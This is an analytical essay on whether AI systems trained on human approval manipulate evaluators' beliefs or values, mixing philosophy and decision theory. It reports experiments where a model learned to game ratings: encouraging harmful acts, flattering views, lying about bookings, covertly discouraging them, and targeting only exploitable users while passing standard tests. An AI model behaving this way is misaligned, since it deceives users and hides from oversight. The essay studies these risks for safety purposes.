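It can also be hard to tell how long a system's horizon is. In 2016 YouTube chose each video by predicting how long the user would keep watching in that session. Such a system makes one choice at a time, but its prediction includes the effects of that choice on the rest of the session. If the company retrains the system on data from its latest version, each round improves both the predictions and the choices based on them. Carroll and colleagues show that, with accurate enough predictions, repeated retraining would lead to the same policy as planning over the whole session. Real predictions are less accurate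 and users' tastes shift, so it is an open question how far this happens in practice.

### What happened when researchers trained on user feedback

In experiments that included the booking assistant, Williams and colleagues tested whether training produces such strategies when no one asks for them. They started with a safety-trained model, Llama-3-8B-Instruct. Over several rounds, they used feedback from simulated users to pick out especially good and bad conversations, then trained the model to give more replies like those in the good ones and fewer like those in the bad ones. They never told the model to manipulate anyone, but they designed users who would reward it for doing so.

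In a therapy setting, users said they badly wanted to do something harmful, such as taking drugs or stealing, and gave good ratings to a chatbot that supported them. The model learned to encourage them. In a political setting, it learned to agree strongly with whatever view the user held, however extreme. In both settings, the model gamed the ratings by flattering desires and opinions that users already had, so it didn't need to change those desires and opinions.

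The booking assistant gave its customers false beliefs. The researchers then used another model to remove harmful conversations from the training data, which stopped the assistant from learning to lie about bookings. But it learned to talk customers out of booking instead, which is harder to detect. A developer who screened training data only for false statements might well get a similar result, because an assistant can raise doubts about whether a trip is a good idea without saying anything false.

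In the setting closest to Bob's, users were unsure whether to try something harmful, such as smoking, for the first time. The model learned to leave out the bad consequences, and many more users went ahead. Those who did had a good experience in the short term, which could raise their ratings for the rest of the conversation. The system thus benefited from a change it had helped cause. However, Williams and colleagues call this set-up unrealistic. They measured what the users did, and the users may have gone ahead because they knew too little about the risks. The experiment doesn't show whether anyone's values changed, and it isn't clear what a value would be in a language model playing a user.

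Manipulation emerged even though the training rewarded the model over only one or two turns of conversation. The researchers also tried horizons of up to ten turns, but training became unstable and harmful behaviour didn't increase significantly. They suspect that their method was too weak. The experiment therefore neither confirms nor refutes the prediction that longer horizons reward more kinds of influence.

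In another version of the therapy setting, only 2% of the users rewarded harmful advice. The model learned to recognise these users from their descriptions and gave harmful advice only to them. Its scores on standard tests for sycophancy (telling people what they want to hear) and toxicity were about the same as before training. If a model could also learn which evaluators' values are easy to change, average results across all evaluators might not reveal that it was targeting them, but the experiment did not test this.

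When the researchers let the model reason in writing before replying, it almost always justified harmful advice by appealing to the user's well-being, sometimes while openly proposing to manipulate users for their own good. The reasoning gave little sign of a plan to exploit anyone. The researchers call these justifications motivated reasoning, because the model seemed to produce reasons for whatever training had rewarded. They also warn that such reasoning may not reflect how a model reaches its answer.

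All of these users were simulated. For evidence from real people, Williams and colleagues cite a study by Wen and colleagues from the same year, in which RLHF led models to mislead human raters about whether answers to factual and coding questions were correct. This is a change in belief, which the accuracy criterion would detect.

Some later papers describe different weaknesses in this kind of training. *Flattery, Fluff, and Fog* (2025) examined reward models and other models that stand in for human raters. On average, features such as flattery, padding and vagueness had a correlation of +0.36 with these models' choices but −0.12 with people's. A system trained on such a reward model could therefore earn more reward by using these features, even though people preferred something else, without influencing any human. *LLM Hypnosis* (2025) examined influence in the opposite direction, from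 users to the model, and found that a small amount of malicious feedback was enough to put false information into the model's answers.

*Large Language Models Should Learn Personalized Rather Than Aggregated Human Preferences* (2026) comes closer to the official's case. It warns, without measuring the effect, that systems adapted to individuals might gradually shift users' preferences in commercially or politically valuable directions, and then appear to be giving users what they want.

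These experiments show that models trained on approval can learn to game ratings, create false beliefs and steer choices. None of the experiments measured a change in anyone's values, but the results make it plausible that models could also learn to change values if that earned better ratings.

Proving that an incentive exists in a theoretical model doesn't show that deployed systems act on it. The theorem describes the best possible policy, which real training may never find. Developers also train systems on things other than approval, and a system usually has no information about the paid rater who will judge it, so it can learn only the kinds of influence that work on raters in general. Carroll and colleagues regard sycophancy in language models as consistent with their account. But according to Williams and colleagues, it remains unclear how much of that sycophancy comes from reinforcement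 learning and how much from the text the models were first trained on.

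## Whether beliefs and values are two different things

Carroll and colleagues combined beliefs and values for a practical reason, which better methods might one day remove. But some philosophers hold that valuing something is the same as believing it to be good, which would make every value a kind of belief. The accuracy criterion covers only beliefs, so it could apply to the change in the official's weights only if these philosophers are right.

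### The Humean view

The best-known case for separating beliefs from values goes back to the eighteenth-century philosopher David Hume. His followers, the Humeans, often explain it by direction of fit. A belief is supposed to fit the world, so if the timetable contradicts what a traveller believes about her flight, she should change the belief. With a desire, the aim is to make the world fit the desire. No fact can refute a desire by itself, so if she wants to arrive early and every flight is late, her desire is unsatisfied but not mistaken, and she has a reason to look for a train.

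In *A Treatise of Human Nature*, Hume allowed that we can call a desire unreasonable when it depends on a false belief, or when we choose means that won't get us what we want. Strictly speaking, the mistake in both cases is in the belief. This is part of what he meant when he wrote that reason "is, and ought only to be, the slave of the passions".

Sinhababu, in *The Humean Theory of Motivation Reformulated and Defended*, gives a modern version with two claims. The first is that action requires a desire and a belief about how to satisfy it, and nothing else. The second is that reasoning can change a desire only if another desire is among the premises. The official who learned that all the savings go to clinics fits this account. She already wanted clinics to have money, and she reasoned from that desire and the new fact to caring more about savings. The official whose weights shifted while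 she learned nothing can't have changed them by reasoning from new facts. Humeans don't deny that such changes happen, since habit, company and tone of voice can all alter what a person wants.

People sometimes seem to acquire a final value just by learning facts. For example, someone reads about how farmers keep pigs and begins to care about pigs for their own sake. A Humean would answer that this person already cared about suffering and has only learned that pigs suffer. That is plausible here, but a Humean can give the same answer in every case, because one can always suppose an earlier desire that was general enough. This makes it hard to test the claim that learning facts alone can't give someone a new final value.

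If the Humeans are right, the accuracy criterion applies to instrumental values but not to final ones, and a developer would need another rule to object to the shift in the official's weights.

### Disagreement in attitude

The American philosopher Charles Stevenson applied a similar division to arguments between people. An attitude, for Stevenson (1963), in *Facts and Values*, is any psychological disposition to be for or against something. Two doctors disagree in belief when they give different causes for an illness, because both beliefs can't be true. Two friends disagree in attitude when one wants to eat at a restaurant that the other dislikes, because they can't both have what they want. (If they argue about which restaurant most people prefer, that is still a disagreement in belief, although the belief is about attitudes.)

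Most moral arguments involve disagreement in both belief and attitude. Stevenson's example is a union that demands higher wages from a company. The two sides may disagree about the cost of living or the company's profits, but their attitudes to the wage rise determine which facts matter. If the company points out that wages were far lower fifty years ago, the union will call this irrelevant, because it is unlikely to change anyone's attitude. If the company agrees to the rise, the argument ends, even if the two sides still disagree about the cost of living.

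In *Ethics and Language* (1944), Stevenson used a chess game to show how we separate beliefs from wants in everyday life. As the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Charles Leslie Stevenson* recounts, an onlooker sees an expert open weakly against a novice and wonders why. The expert may believe the move is strong, or may know it is weak and want to give the novice a chance. We can imagine the expert's beliefs staying the same while the wish to win changes, or the reverse. The example is convincing for ordinary wants, but some wants could still be a special kind of belief. Perhaps the expert goes easy on the novice because they believe kindness is good.

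Stevenson thought that science could settle a dispute about values only if agreement in belief happened to produce agreement in attitude. Suppose a sympathetic person and a cold one agree about all the consequences of public relief for the poor but still disagree about whether to have it. No rational method will settle the matter, but the sympathetic person can describe the sufferings of the poor so movingly that the other begins to care. Stevenson called such methods persuasive, and they include metaphor, repetition and emotionally charged words. He didn't think people should scorn them, because he believed that personalities grow through this kind of influence. Persuasion in his sense therefore isn't always manipulation.

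Stevenson counted as a reason any statement of fact that a speaker thinks likely to change someone's attitude. Richard Brandt, a colleague, objected that a man might turn against socialised medicine on learning that his favourite club would expel anyone who approved of it. On Stevenson's account, the club's rule would be as relevant as any other consideration. Stevenson replied that he was only describing how people argue, and that calling a reason irrelevant is a further ethical judgment about what ought to influence the man.

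This reply seems a fair defence of his theory, but it leaves a problem for anyone who trains an AI system on approval. The assistant could truthfully tell the official that her superior prefers plan A. This would make her beliefs more accurate and might lead her to approve A. To count this as bad influence, a developer would have to decide which truths ought to affect her rating.

### A definition that moves an attitude

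Persuasion can also look like an explanation of what a word means. Stevenson calls a definition persuasive if it gives a familiar word a new descriptive meaning while keeping its emotional force, and if the speaker uses it, knowingly or not, to redirect people's attitudes.

He imagines a community in which "cultured" at first means only "widely read and acquainted with the arts". People admire these qualities, so the word becomes a compliment. They then start applying it loosely to anyone they admire for similar reasons, and its descriptive meaning grows vague. One member, who cares little for reading and a great deal for imagination, announces that the real meaning of "culture" is imaginative sensitivity. Nobody had used the word quite this way before, but it is now vague enough for the change to seem natural. Listeners who accept the definition go on admiring whatever they call culture,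 so they come to admire imagination more and reading less.

The assistant could do the same with "privacy". Suppose it tells the official that real privacy means safety from hackers, and plan A has excellent encryption. If she accepts this, she may still give "privacy" a weight of 0.6, so her values would look unchanged to anyone who recorded only their names and weights. But she would no longer care much that plan A lets the contractor keep copies of the records.

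The assistant may not have told her anything false. Stevenson thought that such definitions use "true" and "real" metaphorically, to mean roughly "to be accepted". If the official comes to think that other people use "privacy" only for safety from hackers, she has a false belief, and the accuracy criterion gives a reason to object. But if the assistant openly proposes a new use of the word and she likes the proposal, her beliefs may all be true.

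### Valuing something as believing it good

Many people would say that the official thinks privacy matters, and doesn't just happen to favour it as she might favour coffee over tea. She would admit that she could be wrong about how much it matters. This is the main attraction of the view that values are beliefs about what is good.

David Lewis defended the Humean side, but his *Desire as Belief II* (1996) gives its opponents a good example. You have to vote on whether to hire Neiss, who would be a delightful colleague, or Meane, who would be a horrible one but is slightly better at philosophy. You reluctantly vote for Meane because you believe that hiring Meane would be good. A belief seems to have moved you to act against your desires. Lewis replied that you also desire to hire the best candidate. That desire is cold, unlike your enthusiasm for having Neiss next door, but he pointed out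 that nobody claimed only warm desires can move us. Each side can explain the vote, so the example doesn't decide between them.

On the belief view, the official's weights would be opinions about how much savings and privacy really matter. She could also be unsure about them. Suppose she gives an even chance to the right weight on savings being 0.2 and to its being 0.6, with the rest of the weight on privacy each time. Her average weight on savings is

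0.5 × 0.2 + 0.5 × 0.6 = 0.4

so she prefers plan B, exactly as if she simply cared about savings to degree 0.4. If an argument then convinces her that 0.6 is correct, she switches to A. A Humean would call this a new value, and a defender of the belief view would call it a new opinion.

If the weight the official gives privacy is an opinion, the accuracy criterion applies to it. The argument was a good influence if 0.6 is closer to the truth than her earlier average, and a bad one otherwise. But applying this test requires knowing the right weight. Researchers could test whether debate improved people's judgments about COVID-19 because they knew the correct answers. Nobody knows the correct answer for how much privacy is worth, and a developer who did could train the system on it directly instead of asking the official.

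The criterion would also allow some strange methods, such as flattery. If the right weight on savings were 0.8, an assistant that flattered the official into adopting it would make her more accurate without giving her any argument for it.

### Lewis's argument against the belief view

Lewis tried to show that the simplest version of the belief view contradicts standard decision theory, the mathematical account of how a rational person's desires depend on probabilities. He tried first in *Desire as Belief* (1988) and again in the 1996 paper.

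Let P(A) be how confident a person is that A is true, V(A) how strongly they want A to be true, and A° the proposition that A is good. In the simplest case A is either good or not, and V runs from 0 to 1. Desire as Belief is the thesis that every rational person satisfies

V(A) = P(A°)

and goes on satisfying it as they learn more. If you are 70% sure that it would be good to hire Meane, you want to hire Meane to degree 0.7. The argument against this has four steps:

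1. In the decision theory that Lewis used, V(A) is an average over the different ways *w* in which A could come true, each weighted by its probability if A is true: V(A) = Σ P(*w* | A) · V(*w*).
2. Suppose the person now learns that A is true. Their confidence in each *w* becomes P(*w* | A), but the average already used those probabilities, so V(A) stays the same. This condition is known as Invariance.
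3. Their confidence that A is good is now P(A° | A). Desire as Belief still has to hold, so V(A) must equal P(A° | A).
4. V(A) hasn't changed, so P(A° | A) = P(A°).

The last line means that learning that A is true can never change a person's opinion of whether A is good. That may hold for some people at some times, but ordinary evidence can make it fail. In a simple case (not Lewis's own), the official hears about a third plan, C. She thinks the city is as likely as not to adopt C, that C is as likely as not to be good, and that the two are unrelated, so each of the four possibilities has probability 1/4. She then learns that the mayor vetoes every bad plan. This rules out the case where C is bad and the city adopts it, and leaves three possibilities with probability 1/3 each.

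C is good in two of the three, so by Desire as Belief her desire for the city to adopt it has degree 2/3. But if the city does adopt C, C is certainly good, so by the same thesis her desire will have degree 1 when she hears the news. According to step 2, the news shouldn't change how much she wants it. The thesis therefore holds only in trivial cases, such as when a person is already certain about everything relevant. Lewis concluded that this simple form of anti-Humeanism is false.

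### Replies to Lewis

One reply rejects step 2. Bradley and Stefánsson point out in *Desire, Expectation, and Invariance* that Invariance conflicts with the decision theory Lewis assumed. In the standard formulation of that theory, V(A) measures how much better than expected it would be for A to turn out true. Once someone is certain of A, its truth is no longer news, so V(A) is zero. Learning that A is true therefore changes V(A), and the step from Desire as Belief to the absurd result fails.

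This doesn't save the thesis in its original form. Bradley and Stefánsson go on to refute every version in which things are simply good or not good, without using Invariance. But they defend a more general version that allows many levels of goodness. This version seems closer to what an anti-Humean should have said all along, since few people think that plans are simply good or not good.

Broome (1991), in *Desire, belief and expectation*, had already proposed that a rational person desires a thing to the degree of its expected goodness. For plan C, this means asking how good things would be if the city adopted it. The answer is 1 both before and after the official hears the news, so the contradiction disappears. Broome thinks Humeans and anti-Humeans should both accept this principle. A Humean can accept it by adding that a thing is good for a person ultimately because they desire it. The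 formula would then be correct without showing that values are beliefs.

Another way out is to say that what "good" refers to depends partly on the speaker's state of mind. Hájek and Pettit (2004), in *Desire Beyond Belief*, call this the indexicality loophole. "It is raining here" makes a different claim in Paris than in Rome, and "A is good" might likewise make a different claim after the speaker's mind changes. In that case Lewis's last step equates confidence in two different propositions. But the accuracy criterion then loses its fixed standard. If the official's new state of mind helps to determine what is good, her new opinion could be true because the assistant changed her state of mind.

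Other papers also reply to Lewis. *David Hume, David Lewis, and Decision Theory* (1997) proves a stronger version of his result, but argues that an anti-Humean could adopt a different decision theory or restrict the result to impossibly ideal reasoners. Campbell's *Against Lewis on 'Desire as Belief'* (2017) argues that the proof depends on an assumption that is false by Lewis's own principles. Lewis's proof concerns one exact equation, and it gives a developer little reason to assume that an evaluator's values can't be true or false, though none of this establishes that values are beliefs.

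### Words that describe and evaluate at once

Some words seem to express a belief and a value together. Philosophers call words such as "cruel", "kind" and "selfish" thick because they describe an action in some detail and also praise or condemn it. "Good" and "wrong" are called thin because they describe much less. Suppose the official is rating a plan that makes disabled people prove every month that they are still disabled, and the assistant calls this cruel. It is unclear whether the assistant has informed her of something or influenced her attitude.

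Stevenson would say it has done both. Calling the rule cruel describes it as causing needless suffering, but also expresses disapproval and encourages her to share that disapproval. If she already knew how much the rule would hurt people and how little it would achieve, calling it cruel would add only the encouragement to disapprove. On this account, we can separate the descriptive part of the message from the rest and check it using the accuracy criterion.

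*Thick Ethical Concepts* (Vayrynen, 2016) surveys the dispute about whether such a split is possible. John McDowell argued that someone who didn't share the concern behind a word like "cruel" might be unable to tell which new cases it applied to, even after memorising a list of cruel acts, because the acts have little in common apart from what makes them objectionable. According to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Supplement to Thick Ethical Concepts*, Rosalind Hursthouse has claimed that even toddlers can understand a rule such as "Be kind to your brother". If children can follow such rules before they have any general idea of right and wrong, then "kind" probably isn't a neutral description combined with "good".

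If thick words like "cruel" can't be split into a description and a value judgment, the official who sees that the monthly test is cruel learns something true and comes to disapprove of the test in a single step. The accuracy criterion would then extend to some values without a complete theory of what is good. It would still need people who can reliably judge what is cruel, and on a disputed policy those people may themselves disagree.

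A developer could require the assistant to describe plans in neutral language, for example by stating how often claimants must attend and how many lose their payments by mistake. If the official's disapproval depended only on the word "cruel", this would remove the word's influence. But if McDowell is right, a neutral description could also leave out what she most needed to notice.

### Finding out what one values

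So far the official has had definite weights, even if she was unsure whether they were correct. Real people often don't know what their weights are. Suppose she has always said that privacy comes first. After a long conversation with the assistant about clinics that closed for lack of money, she says she has realised that savings matter more to her than she thought.

This may be a true discovery. How much she cares about savings is a fact about her, and she can have false beliefs about it, just as Stevenson's friends could be wrong about which restaurant most people prefer. If savings mattered more to her all along, the assistant helped her correct a false belief and did well by the accuracy criterion. But the conversation may have made her care more, and she may have mistaken the new feeling for an old one. She would then have a new value and a false belief about her past.

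The official may also have had no settled weights before the conversation. Stevenson allowed for people whose attitudes conflict and for people who have not yet formed an attitude. If so, she had nothing to discover, and the assistant helped to make up her mind. She would say the same thing in all three cases, so telling them apart would take evidence of what she cared about beforehand.

Some philosophers offer a standard by which a person can be wrong about what is good for them, even if there are no moral truths independent of what people want. Murphy (1999) quotes Peter Railton's proposal that a person's good is what they would want themselves to want if they were "fully and vividly informed" and free of errors in reasoning. By this standard, the official could discover that, for her own sake, she ought to care more about savings. But she is rating plans for a whole city, and what is good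 for her needn't be good for the people in its records. Supporters also disagree about what the ideal person has to know. Railton requires full information, while Brandt requires only established facts. An AI system that told the official facts no one had yet established could therefore bring her closer to Railton's ideal but not to Brandt's.

A person can also doubt their values without assuming that there is a moral truth to find. Stevenson thought a person could sensibly say that many things they approve of may not be right. Someone who says this expects that there are reasons they haven't considered, and is prepared to change their mind when they hear them. The official might doubt her weight of 0.6 on privacy in this way. She would then want the assistant to tell her about anything that ought to change the weight, and she would have to use her current values to judge what ought to change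 it.

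## Telling a new value from a new belief

Even if the Humeans are right that beliefs and final values are different, a developer who wants to apply the accuracy criterion must still find out which of them an assistant changed.

After her conversation, the official scored plan A at 7.0 and plan B at 4.8. New weights of 0.8 for savings and 0.2 for privacy explain these scores. But suppose she kept her old weights, 0.4 and 0.6, and changed her mind about how well each plan protects privacy. Savings then add 0.4 × 8 = 3.2 points to A and 0.4 × 4 = 1.6 points to B, and the rest has to come from privacy:

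Plan A: (7.0 − 3.2) / 0.6 ≈ 6.3

Plan B: (4.8 − 1.6) / 0.6 ≈ 5.3

So an official with her old values, who wrongly believes that A scores 6.3 on privacy and B scores 5.3, would rate the plans exactly as she did. A change in both weights and beliefs could also produce her ratings, such as weights of 0.6 and 0.4 with believed privacy scores of 5.5 and 6.0. Someone who sees only that she chose A knows even less, because with her old weights she would choose A whenever she thought B's lead on privacy was smaller than about 2.7 points.

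Ratings of more plans might seem to help, because it would be a strange coincidence if a separate false belief about each plan happened to imitate new weights. But a single general belief is enough. Suppose the assistant has convinced her that cheap systems hold less data, so that a plan's real privacy score is two-thirds of its savings score plus one-third of the privacy score an auditor would give it. This makes 6.3 for A and 5.3 for B. If *s* is a plan's savings score and *p* is the auditor's privacy score, her old weights now give

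0.4*s* + 0.6 × (2*s* + *p*)/3 = 0.8*s* + 0.2*p*

which is the formula for the new weights. The two explanations agree about every plan she could ever rate.

### Probability times utility

The same problem arises in decision theory, where the belief is how likely an outcome is and the value is how much it matters. Suppose the official thinks plan A has a 30% chance of leaking the records, and she counts a leak as minus 10 points. She therefore takes 3 points off the plan's score. If she takes off only 1.5 points after talking to the assistant, she may now think a leak is half as likely, or she may mind it half as much.

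Bets don't settle the matter either. Imagine that she can have a ticket that pays £100 if the records leak this year, or one that pays £100 if they don't, and that she doesn't care which. The natural conclusion is that she thinks the two equally likely. If the money is worth 10 units of utility to her in both cases, each ticket is worth 0.5 × 10 = 5. But perhaps she would lose her job after a leak and need the money more. She might then think that a leak has a probability of only 0.2, and value the £100 at 25 if there is a leak and 6.25 if there isn't:

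0.2 × 25 = 5

0.8 × 6.25 = 5

Her choices depend only on these products. An observer can always raise one probability, lower the other, and rescale the utilities to keep the products the same, without changing any predicted choice between tickets. Economists call utility state-dependent when, as here, a prize's worth depends on which state of the world occurs.

The statistician Leonard Savage, whose 1954 theory derives a person's probabilities from their choices, avoided this problem by assuming that the event a person would rather bet on doesn't depend on the size of the prize. He labelled this assumption P4. Karni and Schmeidler (1991), in *On the Uniqueness of Subjective Probabilities*, interpret P4 as the assumption that a person's utility function is the same in every state, and object that this assumption is often false.

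Their example is life insurance, where people value money differently depending on whether they will be alive to spend it. Suppose a person's utility is the number of dollars if they are alive, and its square root if they are dead. They can bet on an event with probability 1/20 in which they are alive, or on an event with probability 1/3 in which they are dead. For a prize of $100, the first bet is worth 100/20 = 5 and the second is worth √100/3, or about 3.3, so the person prefers the first. For a prize of $25, the bets are worth 1.25 and about 1.7, so the person prefers the second. This violates P4, although the person's beliefs have not changed.

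Karni and Schmeidler therefore assume P4 only within groups of states, such as all the states in which the person is alive. Choices then determine the relative likelihood of events within a group, but not of the groups themselves. In the official's case, an observer might learn which of two equally harmful leaks she thinks is more likely, but not how likely she thinks a leak is.

She could satisfy P4 and still have state-dependent values. If every sum of money is worth four times as much to her after a leak, the size of the prize never affects which ticket she prefers, so she satisfies P4. But Savage's method would then give a probability of 0.5 when she believes 0.2. *On the Determination of Subjective Probability by Choices* makes a similar point about a rival method of recovering probabilities, whose results may differ from those of a classic theorem even when a person's preferences look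 state-independent.

Watching how she responds to news doesn't settle what she believes. Karni and Schmeidler point out that if two descriptions of a person imply the same choices but start with different probabilities, they will still imply the same choices after both are updated on the same evidence. They propose a convention of scaling the utilities so that a first small gain is worth the same in every state. This yields a single set of probabilities and preserves the standard result that people who dislike risk will still buy some of a risky asset whenever its expected return is higher than a safe one's. Karni and Schmeidler warn that these probabilities needn't be what the person believes, and that they can change with the person's wealth. That may not matter to an economist predicting investments, but a developer checking whether an evaluator has a false belief needs to know what the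 evaluator actually believes.

### Why the simplest explanation doesn't help

So far the official has reasoned correctly from her beliefs and values. Real people also make mistakes, so an observer has to infer those too. Armstrong and Mindermann (2017), in *Occam's razor is insufficient to infer the preferences of irrational agents*, study this problem in inverse reinforcement learning, where a system infers what a person wants from what they do.

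They describe a person by a reward function R and a planner *p*, which is whatever turns the person's wants into behaviour. The planner includes the person's reasoning and biases, and also the effects of false beliefs. Together they produce the person's policy π, which covers every possible situation:

*p*(R) = π

Armstrong and Mindermann assume the observer knows the policy perfectly. For any policy and any reward function, some planner produces that policy from that reward function, because we can choose a planner that produces the policy whatever the reward function is. The official's behaviour is therefore compatible with her wanting anything. Watching her for longer can't help, since the observer already knows everything she would do. Whatever a system then does on her behalf, some reward function that fits her behaviour makes it a mistake at least half as bad as the worst one possible.

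An obvious reply is that most of these planners are absurd, and that we should prefer simple explanations, as scientists generally do. Armstrong and Mindermann measure simplicity by the length of the shortest computer program that could generate the explanation. They then list some absurd explanations that do very well by this measure:

- The person wants nothing, and would act this way whatever they wanted.
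- The person wants, at every moment, to do exactly what they are doing.
- The person wants to avoid exactly what they are doing, and always chooses the worst action by their own standards.

A programmer could write any of these explanations by taking a program for the policy and adding a few lines. Every other explanation must also generate the policy, so none can be much shorter than these.

Simplicity also doesn't favour a sensible explanation over its exact opposite. If we reverse the sign of the reward function and make the planner pursue the opposite of whatever reward it is given, the behaviour stays the same and the program gets only slightly longer. By this measure, an official who cares about privacy and protects it sensibly is about as simple as one who hates privacy but plans so badly that every attempt to destroy it protects it.

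These results require a programming language in which the few extra steps are short. Someone could invent a language that expresses the correct explanation in a single character only if they already knew that explanation. Counting a program's running time as well as its length doesn't remove the problem either.

Armstrong and Mindermann also argue, without proving it, that the correct explanation is more complex than the absurd ones. It would have to include many details of human bias, such as why an irrelevant number affects what people will pay for chocolate more than what they will pay for wine. People from different cultures disagree about which behaviour is rational, so the policy alone is unlikely to supply these details. Even if they are wrong about this, simplicity would still fail to distinguish the correct explanation from its opposite.

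Their poker example is closer to the official's situation. Alice has a very strong hand, which loses only if Bob holds the two remaining tens. Bob has been playing confidently. Alice bets against him, and her bet has two good explanations. She may want to win money and think, based on the cards, that Bob is unlikely to have the tens. Or she may want to flatter Bob by letting him win, and take his confidence as a sign that he has them. Each explanation combines a belief about Bob's hand with a matching wish, and both lead to the same bet.

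In practice, we could watch what Alice does when she knows Bob's cards. Armstrong and Mindermann accept this, but point out that it relies on many assumptions about how people behave. They also suggest looking at how she reaches her decision. If she estimates her chances from the cards and bets when her chances are good, she wants the money. But this works only if we know which processes in her brain represent the cards and which represent Bob, and identifying them requires interpretation too.

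People still judge what others want all the time, and they often agree. Armstrong and Mindermann attribute this agreement to shared assumptions about what humans tend to want and what counts as acting sensibly. They call these normative assumptions and hope that a small number will be enough for a system to learn the rest from data. A developer may well be able to detect that the official's values have changed, but only by relying on assumptions that her behaviour can't confirm.

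This also affects how a system would interpret its own influence. The official's policy includes what she would do after an assistant has manipulated her. If she acts differently after the conversation, one explanation is that she wants different things in that situation and pursues them rationally. Another is that she wants the same things as before, but the assistant has stopped her from acting on them. In the second case, Armstrong and Mindermann would say the assistant has overridden her reward function, because her behaviour now scores poorly on it. But someone has to choose her reward function before applying this definition, and both explanations predict the same behaviour.

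They show that merely allowing for both explanations isn't safe. Suppose a system gives only a 1% probability to the official's new wishes being genuine, and it can choose which wishes to give her. It could pick ones that are extremely easy to satisfy. To put illustrative numbers on it, leaving her alone earns 10 by her original reward function, while changing her earns 5 by the original function and 1,000 by the new one. The expected reward from changing her is

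0.99 × 5 + 0.01 × 1,000 = 14.95

so the system would change her, although it is almost certain that this makes things worse.

### Explaining new tastes without changing them

Economists faced the identification problem when they tried to explain why people buy different things even though prices and incomes seem unchanged. A change in tastes would fit any purchase. In *De Gustibus Non Est Disputandum*, Stigler and Becker (1977) proposed treating tastes as stable and much the same for everyone, and looking instead for changes in skill, information and hidden costs.

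Stigler and Becker suppose that people want most goods for what they can produce with them, using time and skill. One such product is musical appreciation. A person who listens to good music often comes to want more of it, and they explain this as an improvement in the person's skill at producing appreciation rather than a change in taste. For example, if an hour of listening used to give two units of appreciation and now gives four, each unit takes fifteen minutes instead of thirty. The person therefore consumes more appreciation, while valuing each unit as before.

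On this account, heroin works in reverse, because past use reduces the euphoria from each dose. People unwilling to settle for much less euphoria take more of the drug, even as they get less from it.

Advertising is the case closest to an assistant's persuasion. In Stigler and Becker's model, what a consumer gets from a product is

Z = *g* × *x*

where *x* is the amount of the product and *g* is how much of the desired thing the consumer believes each unit provides. Take a necklace that costs £600, bought by someone who wants prestige. If she expects two units of prestige from it, she pays £300 for each. If an advertisement persuades her to expect three, the price per unit falls to £200, and she may buy the necklace without caring more about prestige. Stigler and Becker allow that the knowledge she gets from advertising may be "real or fancied".

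The content of a message probably can't show whether it is informative or persuasive. An accurate offer to sell a genuine dollar bill for ten cents would be very persuasive. An advertisement claiming that Napoleon would have beaten Wellington with the company's machine gun still conveys that machine guns weren't available at the time.

Stigler and Becker reinterpret familiar observations rather than collect new data, and they derive predictions from their thesis. One is that young people will adapt more than old people to a permanent change in their surroundings, because the young have more years to benefit from new skills. Stigler and Becker acknowledge that their thesis can't be proved directly, and they want economists to judge it by its usefulness. This seems a reasonable policy for economics, but it isn't evidence that tastes never change. The thesis is as hard to test as the Humean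 reply about the person who came to care about pigs.

We can redescribe the official's month with the sharing app in the same way. Perhaps she always wanted peace of mind, and has learned to have it with less privacy. But the accuracy criterion still wouldn't cover the whole change, because a skill at living without privacy is neither true nor false. A developer who accepted Stigler and Becker's account would need another way to judge that skill.

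### Testing how persuasion works

Other economists have looked for differences that show up in behaviour. *Persuasion* (DellaVigna and Gentzkow, 2010) surveys research on messages to consumers, voters, donors and investors, and divides theories of how such messages work into belief-based and preference-based ones. Belief-based theories predict that a message will have less effect on people who already know the facts, and that people will discount a source with an obvious interest.

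One test of the first prediction used a new brand of yogurt. For households that had never bought it, one more television advertisement a week had the same effect as a price cut of ten cents. For households that had bought it before, the effect was a fifth of that size and not distinguishable from zero. This suggests that the advertisements mostly gave information, which people who had eaten the yogurt didn't need. But the result isn't conclusive, because tastes may also be easier to change before people have tried a product.

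Newspaper endorsements in the 2000 American presidential election test the second. A Denver newspaper's unexpected endorsement of Al Gore raised his support from 52.0% to 55.1%, while the *New York Times*'s entirely predictable endorsement raised it only from 75.0% to 75.5%. People who treat an endorsement as evidence should respond this way, although the estimates for predictable endorsements were imprecise.

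A developer could try something similar by telling evaluators that an assistant earns more when they approve cheap plans. If they then discount its advice, it was probably affecting their beliefs, but if they don't, it wasn't necessarily affecting their values. In an experiment that DellaVigna and Gentzkow describe, people estimated the number of coins in a jar with help from advisers who had a closer look. Their estimates were 28% higher when the advisers earned more for high guesses, even though everyone knew about the incentive. The number of coins is purely a question of fact, so these people had trusted a biased source too much.

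Preference-based theories predict that a message can work without conveying any information. The best evidence comes from a South African lender that mailed loan offers to more than 53,000 former clients and randomly varied the contents. Some letters had a photograph of a woman, which contained no facts about the loan. Of the clients who received these letters, 9.1% applied, compared with 8.5% of those whose letter had no photograph. Cutting the monthly interest rate from 6.5% to 4.5% had about the same effect.

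These theories also predict that people will sometimes make an effort to avoid a message, which makes little sense if it only offers information they could ignore. In a door-to-door charity campaign, some households received a notice the day before the visit. The notice reduced the share of people who were at home by 10% to 25%, and donations fell by 30% when the notice included a box to tick to decline the visit. DellaVigna and Gentzkow attribute this to social pressure.

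Neither finding shows that anyone came to care about something new. The people who stayed away from home may have disliked refusing a collector at the door but valued the charity as much as before. The photograph may have drawn attention to the letter, or made the lender seem friendlier, which would be a change in belief. DellaVigna and Gentzkow acknowledge that such effects blur their distinction, and that they stretch the word "preference" to include emotion and other influences besides information.

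Whether a theory is classified as being about values or beliefs also depends on how one describes it. DellaVigna and Gentzkow list Stigler and Becker's account of advertising among the preference-based theories in *Persuasion* (2009), the earlier working-paper version of their survey, because advertising enters the utility function directly. Stigler and Becker had presented their account as one in which advertising leaves tastes unchanged. Both descriptions fit the same equation, since the consumer's utility depends on Z, and Z depends on what the advertisement made her expect.

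### What extra measurements can show

A developer can't use ratings of finished plans to distinguish between the two explanations of the official's scores, but can ask the official other questions. If she answers accurately, the explanations predict different replies.

| Question | If only her weights changed | If only her beliefs changed |
|---|---|---|
| How well does plan A protect privacy? | 3 | 6.3 |
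| How would you score plan A, taking its privacy score to be 3? | 7.0 | 5.0 |
| How many points of privacy would you give up for one more point of savings? | 4 | 0.67 |

Asking about her beliefs is the most direct approach, but it assumes that she reports the belief that guided her rating. People often look for justifications after making a choice. If she approved A because she now cares more about savings, she might persuade herself afterward that its privacy protection is quite good, and a change in her values would look like a change in her beliefs. The question also assumes that "privacy" means the same to her as before. If the assistant has taught her to use the word only for safety from hackers, she might truthfully give A a high privacy score. Asking how long the contractor may keep its copies of the records would be better, because it leaves less room for a new definition.

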